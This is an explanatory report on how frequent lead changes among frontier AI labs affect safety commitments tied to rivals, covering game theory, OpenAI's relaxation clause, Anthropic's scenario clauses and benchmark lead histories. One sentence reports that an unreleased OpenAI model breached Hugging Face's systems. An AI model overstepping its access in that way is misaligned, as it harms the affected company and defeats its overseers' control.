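# Frequent lead changes among frontier AI labs and the stability of conditional safety commitments

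## Background: AI races, leads and promises that depend on rivals

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, train models that are not far behind. These companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and people in the industry commonly call this competition a race.

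Most frontier labs also publish a safety framework, a policy setting out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more dangerous. A typical framework names some dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, sets a threshold for each, and lists the protections required once a model crosses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such rules "if-then commitments". At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of these policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Many of the measures are voluntary, though the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require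 companies to have a framework.

An ordinary if-then commitment depends on what the company's own model can do. Some companies have added conditions about other companies. A conditional commitment is a safety commitment whose force depends on what competitors do or on the company's position in the race. One kind, a relaxation clause, lets a company lower its requirements because of something a competitor has done. Another, a leader-restraint clause, requires extra caution from a company only while it has a clear lead. A clause's trigger is the event or finding that makes it apply.

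Safety promises that depend on rivals are older than the frameworks. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before OpenAI did. The promise would have restrained OpenAI only if it were about to lose the race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) quote it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* as a way to avoid a harmful race.

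A company might make its caution depend on its rivals because caution may achieve little if they don't share it. Suppose a lab holds back a finished model for three months of extra testing, and a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime. The cautious lab loses sales, the public faces much the same danger as before, and the lead may pass to a company that tests less. The delay prevents only the marginal risk of the lab's model, meaning the risk it would have added to what competitors' models already impose. This marginal risk may be small even where the absolute risk is large. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, name this reasoning as one obstacle to slowing down, since each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had expressed a similar worry in a petition for an international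 framework to slow development, acknowledging that no lab could do it alone under "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

This kind of clause can make a promise practical for one company but weaken the promises of several, because every rival can use the same reasoning. If one lab relaxes its requirements because a competitor has weaker ones, the competitor has less reason to strengthen its own, and a third company can point to both to justify weaker requirements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes how companies find it harder to keep stricter safeguards when another adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers.

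All of this assumes that being ahead is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues cite research in which companies that entered a market late often did better than the pioneers, because they could copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. If that holds for AI, speed is worth less and the pressure to cut corners is weaker. Their analysis, like most of the literature on AI races, covers the more pessimistic case in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

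### Two games

Game theory shows when a promise of the form "we will hold back if you do" can work. Suppose two labs, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers in the table rank the outcomes by their overall value to each lab, including profit, reputation, and the lab's own exposure to an accident. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
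|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both labs to race. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either lab could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing while the other held back.

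Racing against a restrained rival might be no better than joint restraint if racing brings a serious chance of a disaster that would ruin the winner along with everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives these payoffs for the stag hunt, also known as the assurance game. In the original story, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

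| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each lab now prefers restraint if the other is restrained (a payoff of 4 against 3) and prefers racing if the other races (3 against 0). There are two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both labs prefer mutual restraint, but they can still end up racing if neither is sure the other will be restrained.

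Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3 regardless, so A should restrain only if *p* is above 3/4. This high threshold comes from the particular payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), study a race between states to build superintelligence, which they regard as extremely dangerous even for the winner. They assign 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing against a restrained rival, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to restraint against a racing rival. With those payoffs, restraint is better when 10*p* exceeds 2*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 1/9. The more joint restraint is worth compared with a race, the less confident A needs to be that B will restrain. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better however confident A is, because 3*p* is always smaller than 5*p* + (1 − *p*).

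Askell and colleagues make the same comparison in general form and derive from it five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies. One is trust, the *p* of the calculation. The other four are a larger gain when companies all hold back, a smaller loss for a company that holds back when its rival does not, a smaller gain for a company that races while its rival holds back, and a larger loss when everyone races. They expect cooperation to be harder when the frontrunners are close, since a lab nearly level with its rival has more to gain by abandoning cooperation and knows that its rival does too.

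A lab's reasons for keeping a conditional promise depend heavily on which of the two games it is playing. In the assurance game, a lab that promises to hold back if its rival does will want to keep that promise, and needs little more than good evidence about the rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab whose rival is already holding back does best by breaking its word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for conditional intentions in general, questioning why the other player should expect someone to carry out an intention when there is a benefit in ignoring it. A promise in the prisoner's dilemma therefore needs to be backed by a serious penalty for breaking it, such as legal sanctions, a loss of reputation or retaliation by the rival.

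Sources disagree about which game the frontier labs are in. Axios calls their situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence race between states is an assurance game, because the dangers outweigh the prize. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. That division seems sensible, and under it the same two companies could face one game over how fast to train and another over which safeguards to install. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is also about states, the answer depends on variables such as the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage and the cost of an uncontrolled system. These labels rest on assumed payoffs, so a company could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending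 on how likely it thinks a disaster is and how much of the loss it expects to bear.

Real labs also compete over more than one round. A lab that races today may face a rival that refuses to hold back next year, and this threat can make restraint worthwhile even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The threat matters less the more a lab discounts the future, which means valuing a later payoff below an equal one today. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 today if it comes in one quarter and 81 if it comes in two. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the race continues for another round, so a company that expects the race to end soon has less to fear from retaliation.

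### What it means to be ahead

A lead change occurs when another lab's best model passes the leading lab's best model. Repeated lead changes are called leapfrogging. If the new top model comes from the lab that already led, the event is a self-replacement. A stable leader is a lab that stays ahead for much longer than its rivals need to develop a new model, though it may replace its own top model every few weeks.

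A change in the leading model is easy to mistake for a change in the leading company. The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single measure. It counted 17 leading models between the end of GPT-4's long lead in February 2024 and June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". But OpenAI's o1-mini, which took the lead in September 2024, lost it in December to OpenAI's own o1. That change would not have affected any promise that depends on which company leads.

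Even a correct count of lead changes measures only how often they happen, not how large the leads are. Two labs might swap places every two months by margins too small to notice in use, or once in two years by margins that take a year to close. A lab may also stay just ahead for a long time. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top estimated score as a new leader, and it warns that some of these differences fall within the margin of error. In its data to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, with a confidence interval more than eleven points wide around each score. Those scores would have given little basis for applying a leader-restraint clause that requires a clear lead.

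Visibility, or how well anyone can tell who leads and by how much, is limited. Benchmarks are imprecise and cover only the models that outsiders or developers have tested. Companies also have unreleased models, so a race can look close and steady in public while one company is well ahead in private. The deployment lag is the time between a lab having a capability internally and rivals being able to observe it. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, which is development at full speed, with pacing, which holds development to the speed at which safety work advances. In their model, a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm that secretly starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

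A leader-restraint clause depends mainly on the size of the gap between the leader and its rivals, and a company must be able to see that gap to know that the clause binds it. To apply a relaxation clause, a company must know what a competitor has built or released, and often how well the competitor protects it. The frequency of lead changes determines how often a clause tied to position would start or stop binding a given company. Frequent lead changes alone do not show that gaps are small or that rivals know where they stand.

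### Triggering, racing and trust

Whether conditional commitments fare worse when the lead keeps changing hands, compared with a race that has one stable leader, is really three questions.

One question is how often clauses that depend on rivals would apply, and to which companies. The wording of the frameworks shows what triggers a clause and who decides that it has been triggered. Release histories show how often public models have changed rank. Together, these can be used to calculate the share of time a given kind of clause would be in force, under stated assumptions about how long leads last and how large a gap counts as a "clear" lead. The histories leave out unreleased models, so the result is at best an estimate for the race among public models. It also matters whether a company restores its requirements once the trigger has gone. If it doesn't, a rival's brief lead can have a lasting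 effect.

Economic models are the main tool for studying how much reason companies have to race, because they can compare close and lopsided races with everything else held fixed. Their conclusions depend on their assumptions, especially about the size of the prize, the danger of a disaster and what firms know about each other. Experiments test whether people respond to such incentives as the theory predicts, but the experimenter still chooses the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns a player more points in every round, whatever the other player does, but it carries a risk of losing everything, which builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Joint safety is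 therefore the better outcome only if the maximum risk is above about 13%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the same game to language models, so its results are weaker evidence about boards of directors.

The remaining question is whether rivals, governments and the public can trust a company to hold back when its commitment requires it, even if that means losing the lead. The theory of repeated games can show when keeping such a promise is in a company's interest. What companies have done under competitive pressure is more direct evidence, but there are few cases, and a company that drops a safeguard rarely gives competition as its only reason. Proposals for rules that apply to every lab regardless of rank, such as the common risk thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, are a useful comparison because a lead change would not alter any company's obligations under them.

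## What the clauses say and what would trigger them

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both include clauses that depend on their competitors. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic promises extra caution if it is clearly ahead or if its strongest rivals are also being careful. None of these clauses applies simply because a rival has taken the lead. A lead change directly affects only Anthropic's promise to hold back while it is clearly ahead, and that obligation ends if a rival catches up.

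### OpenAI's permission to relax

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

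The relaxation clause concerns a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires in the same area, subject to four conditions, which also appear in the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025):

1. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
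2. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI does not have to be behind its rivals to use the clause. If a rival overtook OpenAI with a well-protected model, the clause would give OpenAI no new freedom. OpenAI could be a year ahead and still use the clause if a smaller company released a model past the High threshold in biology with no working safeguards. Rivals' progress does not move that threshold, because OpenAI defines it by comparison with the tools available in 2021. Lead changes matter only indirectly, because a race with several labs near the front puts more companies over the thresholds, and any one of them might be careless.

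Some of what OpenAI must confirm is easier to check than the rest. It could test a released model's abilities itself and see how easily users can get around its refusals. It would know less about any monitoring the rival does out of users' sight, and very little about an unreleased model. The clause nevertheless covers models that a rival has developed but not released, though the announcement mentions only releases.

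In the 2025 text, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards" in response to a rival's Critical model, but it is also unclear whether that includes the halt. This now matters in practice because OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity.

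The clause doesn't specify who decides. Under the framework's general procedure, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders makes recommendations, the company's top leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. No one outside OpenAI has to agree that the rival's safeguards are weaker.

OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions, and this may matter more than the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must take into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence of how other developers protect models that have crossed the thresholds. None of the four conditions applies to this step. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's planned safeguards for its next model look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing an adjustment. Under the framework, the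 group decides how much weight to give this factor.

OpenAI set no date or procedure for restoring safeguards that it has lowered. The fourth condition partly remedies this, because if a rival improves its protections, OpenAI must stay above the new level. But if the rival withdraws its model, or OpenAI retakes the lead, the clause does not require OpenAI to return to its earlier standard. The lower requirements can therefore outlast their cause. The cause itself would last if the rival had published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because copies would stay in circulation whatever the rival did next.

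Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the 2025 update singled out this clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that is harsh about much of the document, is more favourable about the clause. It welcomes the promise to stay more protective than the rival and to share the evidence, and suggests that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. However, its author doubts that OpenAI would keep the promise.

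OpenAI may change or remove the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the revision is meant to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and does not mention competitors' conduct. OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework when it rated Astra on September 1.

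A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, could also limit a relaxation. It is written for regulators and sets out how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it until further measures have sufficiently reduced the risk, and this rule has no exception for what rivals do. It also covers smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The rule would still apply if OpenAI lowered a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI itself judges what risk is acceptable.

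### Why each company can cite the others

OpenAI's clause relies on the marginal-risk argument. This argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one badly protected model. The main objection is that every company can make the same argument at once.

Suppose one badly protected model creates a 10% annual chance of catastrophe, and each additional one adds only one percentage point because attackers gain little from a wider choice. If five companies each have such a model, the risk is 14%. Each company can correctly say that tightening its own safeguards would only lower the risk to 13%, but if all five did so, the risk from these models would fall to almost nothing. The five marginal contributions add up to five points, so if each company counts only its own, none of them counts the other nine.

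The first company to weaken its safeguards cannot make this argument, because it adds the full ten points. OpenAI's clause accounts for this by applying only after another developer has gone first. The duty to remain more protective also prevents a downward spiral between two companies. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to just above 3. If the rival had the same clause, it could not then use OpenAI to justify going lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. But if a third developer released a comparable model with a score of 1, both could move down towards 1. The minimum for everyone else therefore depends on the least careful company with a sufficiently dangerous model, whether or not that company is in the lead.

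Marginal risk is a much weaker justification when the danger is an accident, such as a company losing control of its own model. If five labs each run an independent 2% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The fifth lab adds about 1.8 points, nearly all of its own 2% risk. OpenAI's clause still covers AI self-improvement, where the company lists threats to human control among the dangers. If OpenAI applies it strictly, the condition about overall risk should rule out most relaxations in that area.

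### Anthropic's three scenarios

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy included a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic cited a collective action problem as the reason and declined to commit to the stricter set alone.

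In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic unconditionally promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Appendix A describes three scenarios in which competitors' progress or conduct would require the company to do more.

The first, "Anthropic in the lead", is a leader-restraint clause. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then require a strong argument, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

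Doubt about rivals can keep this duty from starting and can also end it. The duty begins only with clear evidence that nobody else is close, and it ends once Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. It is difficult to show that no other company is secretly close, and a long lag before deployment makes it harder. Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or as a "significant" lead. Two honest executives could look at a rival thought to be five months behind and disagree about whether the clause applied.

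Anthropic's duty to delay can end when a rival comes close, even if the rival never takes the lead. Changes in first place on public benchmarks have no effect as long as none of the companies' models is highly capable. If Anthropic lost its lead and later pulled clearly ahead again, the same conditions would bring the duty back. However, Appendix A contains no promise to withdraw a model that Anthropic deployed in the meantime.

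The second scenario, "Competitors have strong safety measures", requires strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay its own development and deployment until it can. This is close to the promise that works in an assurance game, which is to hold back if the others do. The commitment applies whether Anthropic is first or last, so a lead change does not affect it. However, a single competitor that is careless or keeps its safety work secret is enough to prevent it from applying.

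The third scenario, "general upleveling", needs only one competitor and applies to models at any level. Anthropic must have strong evidence that the competitor has adopted a measure that reduces the risks Anthropic prioritises significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent does, and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower effort or cost. Anthropic then promises to make a significant effort to match the competitor, but not necessarily to delay. OpenAI's new monitoring system is a possible example. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that the system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If Anthropic found that system significantly better than its own and could copy it at about the same cost, the third commitment would apply whether OpenAI was ahead or behind.

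The scenarios leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and only one rival can show that it has contained the risk. The first scenario does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the other rival cannot show that it has contained the risk. Appendix A then does not oblige Anthropic to delay, although this is probably the most dangerous of the likely situations. The result is similar if Anthropic knows too little about its rivals.

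Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It also writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, a point it clarified in version 3.1 after readers' comments (Anthropic, 2026). A promise to consider pausing gives outsiders little to hold the company to, but it does make clear that Anthropic can pause even when no trigger has been met.

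### What makes a model "highly capable"

Anthropic's first two scenarios apply only once a highly capable model exists or is close. A model counts as highly capable if it reaches a threshold for automating AI research and development. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set that threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity.

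Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second requires a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably related to automated research. For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

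Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one. Because the gains multiply, this would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

If progress continued at the ninefold rate but would have dropped to threefold without AI tools, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed by the acceleration route, because overall progress would not have sped up. Anthropic explained in July that it wants to capture the beginning of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the creation of better ones. It also acknowledged that the threshold has been hard to put into practical terms.

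If a highly capable model did double the pace of progress, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a six-month lead does at the old rate. A company's lead could stay the same in months but become much larger in capability, and Appendix A does not specify which measure determines whether a lead is significant.

Neither the July policy nor Anthropic's log of policy updates, which runs to late May 2026, contains an announcement that a model has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold in version 2 of the policy. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. That finding does not cover the version 3 threshold or later models. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the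 relevant thresholds, so a crossing should become public there, if not earlier.

Anthropic makes the decision itself and also writes the definition, which it revised twice between February and July. The board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see a change but have no guarantee of advance warning and no say in it.

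### Going ahead when the risk is high

Even when no scenario obliges it to delay, Anthropic has to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It does so in the Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. An extra procedure applies if Anthropic finds that systems like its own are creating a high absolute risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly on the ground that its own marginal risk is low. The report must then cover four more subjects:

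- how Anthropic's current and future models, and their protections, compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier
- what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report. The trust can ask for an external review. This review is required if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important.

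This is stricter than OpenAI's clause about who must agree, but less strict about what they must establish. Anthropic does not have to confirm that a particular rival has acted carelessly, or keep its own safeguards above that rival's. Its definition of marginal risk refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which treats other companies' behaviour as fixed, though those companies may be reasoning the same way about Anthropic. The requirement to report on its advocacy modestly offsets this problem, since Anthropic must say what it has done to change the conditions it cites as a reason for going ahead.

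The size of the lead matters even though the procedure sets no condition about it. Suppose that releasing a certain model without adequate safeguards creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, and that a rival will certainly release an equivalent one. Waiting for the rival to release first would avoid a risk of about 11% if the rival is 12 months behind, but only about 2% if it is two months behind. A lab with close competitors can therefore make the marginal-risk argument even while it leads, while a stable leader would find this much harder. OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point because it requires the rival to have acted already.

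### The clauses side by side

The table includes the two procedures in which a company considers competitors' models, though they are not written as relaxation clauses. "Announcement" refers to what the company must publish when it relies on the clause.

| Clause | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who decides | Announcement | If the lead changes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: relaxation clause | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it, and assess that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | OpenAI's leadership, under its general procedure | Required, with information showing that OpenAI remains more protective | No effect, and no rule for restoring safeguards |
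| OpenAI: baseline risk in ordinary decisions | Other developers have deployed models past the thresholds | A review of those models and any public evidence of their safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No separate announcement of this factor | No effect |
| Anthropic: in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors to begin; Anthropic's own belief to end | Appendix A names no one; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | None specific to the clause; Risk Reports discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold | Duty ends when the significant lead does, and returns if the conditions do |
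| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can show that it has contained catastrophic risk | "Strong evidence" about all of them | As above | None specific to the clause | No effect; duty depends on competitors' safety |
| Anthropic: general upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | As above | None specific to the clause | No effect |
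| Anthropic: marginal-risk procedure | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on its low marginal risk to go ahead | A reasoned comparison with competitors, with no fixed standard | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if the argument plays a major role | Required in the Risk Report, with possible redactions | No automatic effect; Anthropic reviews past decisions in its next report |

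## How often the lead has changed hands

The top-scoring AI model has changed about every seven weeks since early 2024, but the top lab has changed only about half as often. OpenAI was ahead on Epoch AI's scores 93% of the time between September 2024 and June 2026. The lead then passed between Anthropic and OpenAI three times in five months. Most winning margins were small, and in September 2026 different labs ranked first on two widely used indexes.

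### Counting models

Epoch AI counted a model as the leader if it scored higher on the ECI than every model released before it. Its lead ran from its release date until a developer released a higher-scoring model. GPT-4, the first model in the comparison, led for 352 days, from March 14, 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. None of the next 17 leading models held the lead for 100 days. The longest of these leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median was about seven weeks.

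Epoch ranked past models by its current estimates. It refits all the scores together as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores can change, and someone judging the evidence in March 2025 might have picked a different leader. Epoch expects that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. GPT-5.5 Pro still held the lead when the data ended.

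The Decoder suggests these figures may mean that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, or that competition has become much fiercer since. Shorter leads for individual models are weak evidence of fiercer competition, though, because a lab that releases models more often also shortens the leads of its own earlier ones.

### Counting labs

The table below groups the leading models by developer. For the period up to June 2026, it uses scores that Epoch AI had published by September 1, 2026. The last two rows use later scores, which Epoch reported in whole points. The final column gives the largest gap in each period between the leading lab's best model and the best model from any other lab.

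| Leading lab | From | Until | Days | Leading models | Largest gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mar 14, 2023 | Feb 29, 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 | Never below 5.1 |
| Anthropic | Feb 29, 2024 | Apr 9, 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | Apr 9, 2024 | Jun 20, 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Jun 20, 2024 | Sep 12, 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | Sep 12, 2024 | Mar 25, 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 | 7.5 |
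| Google | Mar 25, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | Apr 16, 2025 | Nov 18, 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 3.4 |
| Google | Nov 18, 2025 | Dec 11, 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | Dec 11, 2025 | Jun 9, 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.8 |
| Anthropic | Jun 9, 2026 | Early Sep 2026 | About 85 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 |
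| OpenAI | Early Sep 2026 | Nov 9, 2026 | About 65 | GPT-6 Astra | About 3, later a tie |
| Anthropic | Nov 9, 2026 | At least Nov 17, 2026 | – | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 |

The September scores give 16 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, one fewer than Epoch's study. The missing model may be Claude Opus 4.6, which narrowly beat the previous record in the study's data but falls just short of it in the newer scores. OpenAI released the higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, so the difference does not affect which lab led. The two sources also disagree on the date of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study's figures imply March 25, 2025, while the September data give March 31, which would cut Google's first period in the lead from 22 days to 16.

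Of the 16 new leaders, eight came from a lab that was not already ahead. The other eight were OpenAI models that replaced OpenAI's own leading model. In the 831 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%.

Since February 2024, the median lead has lasted about 11 weeks, but few leads were close to that length. OpenAI held three that lasted six or seven months each, and Google held two of about three weeks. A company whose safety commitment depended on being first would therefore have faced long stretches without a change of leader, interrupted by short ones.

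OpenAI's position from late 2024 to mid-2026 partly fits the definition of a stable leader. During OpenAI's last long period in front, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, at intervals of 70 and 42 days, and none of them took the lead. But release intervals can be much shorter than the time a lab needs to develop a model, and even OpenAI's larger leads did not last. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 2026, it was 5.8 ECI points ahead of Anthropic's highest-scoring model. The ECI record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that lead was equal to about five months of progress, but Anthropic closed it in 47 days.

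### From Fable 5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Claude Fable 5 put Anthropic in front in June 2026 for the first time in almost two years. OpenAI regained the lead in early September with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 against 164 for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tied Astra at 169, as Mantell and Stewart reported in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Astra's score had risen three points since early September and Fable 5.1's had risen two, although neither model had changed.

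Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which became publicly available on October 13, scored 166, three points behind the lead, or about 11 weeks of progress at the recent pace. This was the closest Google had come to the lead since February.

On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the old record. At 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but they treat it as only one data point.

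OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as the top two on the ECI. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts Fable 5.2 first on a separate index, so Anthropic was probably still ahead in mid-November.

### How certain the rankings are

The ECI uses a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. Benchmarks also differ in steepness, *k*, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. In its usual form, the expected score is

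1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

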